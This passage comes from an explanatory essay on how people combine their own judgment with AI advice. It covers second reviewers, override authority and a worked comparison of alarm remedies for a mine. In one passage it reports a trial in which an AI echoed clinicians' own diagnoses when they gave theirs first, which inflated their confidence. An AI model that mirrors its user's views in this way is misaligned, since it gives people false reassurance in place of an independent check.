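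*Adaptive support* instead changes how much help people get, or when they get it. For example, a system might give a skilled radiologist no advice on the cases they usually get right and give a beginner more. Zhang calls the first results on simple tasks promising but warns that the system could be wrong each time it guesses something about the user. The system would also need plenty of data on each worker. Measuring one operator's bad-switch rate with any precision took about 50 cases of wrong advice, and a system that adapts to different kinds of case would need about 50 for each kind.

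### Does a second reviewer help?

Saberi argues, without testing the claim, that a colleague of another type can reduce the effect of an error. A skeptic might pass a flagged email to an interactor or a delegator, who would act on the flag. A delegator might pass a wrongly flagged email to an interactor, who would check it again.

A mixed team's decisions depend on how it combines its members' opinions. Suppose John works with an engineer who obeys every alarm. If either of them can order an evacuation, they evacuate at every alarm, as the obedient engineer would alone. If both have to agree, they evacuate only when John wants to. Either way, the pair doesn't tell genuine alarms from false ones any better.

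A reviewer who can tell real alerts from false ones is more useful, but a single reviewer also makes mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security centre whose detector catches 98.4% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. When analysts have time to review every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but only 88.5% of attacks lead to action because the analysts wrongly dismiss one in ten of the attacks detected.

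These figures imply that an analyst fails to dismiss about 5% of false alerts. If a second analyst, equally good and fully independent, had to agree before anyone dismissed an alert, 97.4% of attacks would lead to action. The false-alarm rate would be 1.4%, still a tenth of the rate without review.

Real reviewers are rarely so independent, especially when they look at the same AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

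If two very experienced readers erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 30% of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. They would probably both be wrong more often if they saw the same misleading suggestion. A second reviewer should therefore judge the case before seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's verdict.

The second reviewer also has to speak up, and the first has to listen. Employers can test this in a simulator. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, someone working with the researchers played a bedside nurse and challenged clinicians' decisions about unsafe AI recommendations. A mine could have someone challenge John in the same way during a drill.

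An AI can also be the second reviewer, but it may repeat what it has just read. In the clinical trial *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and others gave theirs first. The researchers examined 58 cases. The AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

Yet 97% of the clinicians who had gone first said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses. Some of that confidence probably came from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas. A hospital could keep the two opinions independent by having the AI assess the patient's data before it receives the clinician's opinion, and by showing the AI's answer only after the clinician has committed to one.

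### Who should be able to overrule the AI, and when should it stay out?

The evidence gives reasons both to limit overrides and to allow them. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, so the court might have prevented some misconduct by limiting their overrides. But the telecommunications company that couldn't stop its repair program allegedly wasted millions, and bank staff had few ways to correct a loan refusal that didn't account for a natural disaster.

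An employer can give workers partial authority. For example, it can let anyone take the safe action alone, such as evacuating a mine, but require two people to cancel it. This makes sense where the safe action does much less harm than the danger it guards against. It would work badly for a gun detector at a school, because calling armed police there is itself dangerous.

At Kenwood High School, the false alert would not have set off the police response if principals had received only the alerts the trained reviewers had confirmed. But a warning about a real gun would then have reached the principal a minute or two later.

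For some tasks, it may be best to leave out either the AI or the person. The MIT IDE interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) covers disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. In-Mind suggests letting the AI decide alone when it is very confident and the person tends to struggle, and sending the case to a person when the AI is unsure or the person is particularly good at the task.

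In the nurse study by Morey, Rayo and Woods, hiding the misleading predictions would have prevented errors on patients whom participants found easy to assess without AI. But the hospital would have to identify such patients before it knew the prediction was wrong. People who received only the cases the AI can't handle would also lose practice with ordinary ones, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

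### Choosing a remedy for John's mine

The mine can compare these remedies using the figures from its risk matrix, where John evacuates on 40% of alarms and leaving miners in danger is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary evacuations. A careful colleague who checks each alarm dismisses 90% of false alarms and 5% of genuine ones.

| Remedy | Miners left in danger | Unnecessary evacuations | Yearly harm, in unnecessary evacuations |
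|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 7 years | Once a year | 152 |
| Sensor that catches every danger | Once in 7 years | Once a year | 151 |
| Higher threshold, John unchanged | Once in 6 years | Once in 10 years | 156 |
| John and the colleague must both agree to dismiss an alarm | Once in 100 years | About once a year | 11 |
| Automatic evacuation at every alarm | Once in 400 years | 2 or 3 times a year | 5 |
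| Automatic evacuation at red alarms, colleague checks amber ones | Once in 320 years | Once in 2 years | 4 |

As before, a better sensor hardly helps, and a higher threshold helps only if it changes John's behaviour. Requiring a colleague's agreement before anyone dismisses an alarm removes more than 90% of the harm and needs no new equipment. But this assumes the colleague judges independently. If John has convinced the colleague that the alarms are always false, the harm stays at 152.

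The last two remedies are too close to rank using invented figures. But the two-level alarm would cause far fewer unnecessary evacuations, so the staff would have less reason to switch it off, the way Target's security team switched off automatic deletion. It would also add little work for the colleague, who would have two or three amber alarms a year to check. If the colleague didn't answer within a few minutes, the evacuation should start anyway.

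The mine would first have to confirm on past sensor data that red alarms catch most of the dangers, then run drills to see whether the colleague checks amber alarms as well as assumed in the table. If the sensor can't separate the two levels, or if a tunnel can collapse before anyone finishes checking, the mine should evacuate at every alarm. In either case, John should still be able to order an evacuation himself, but not to cancel one alone.
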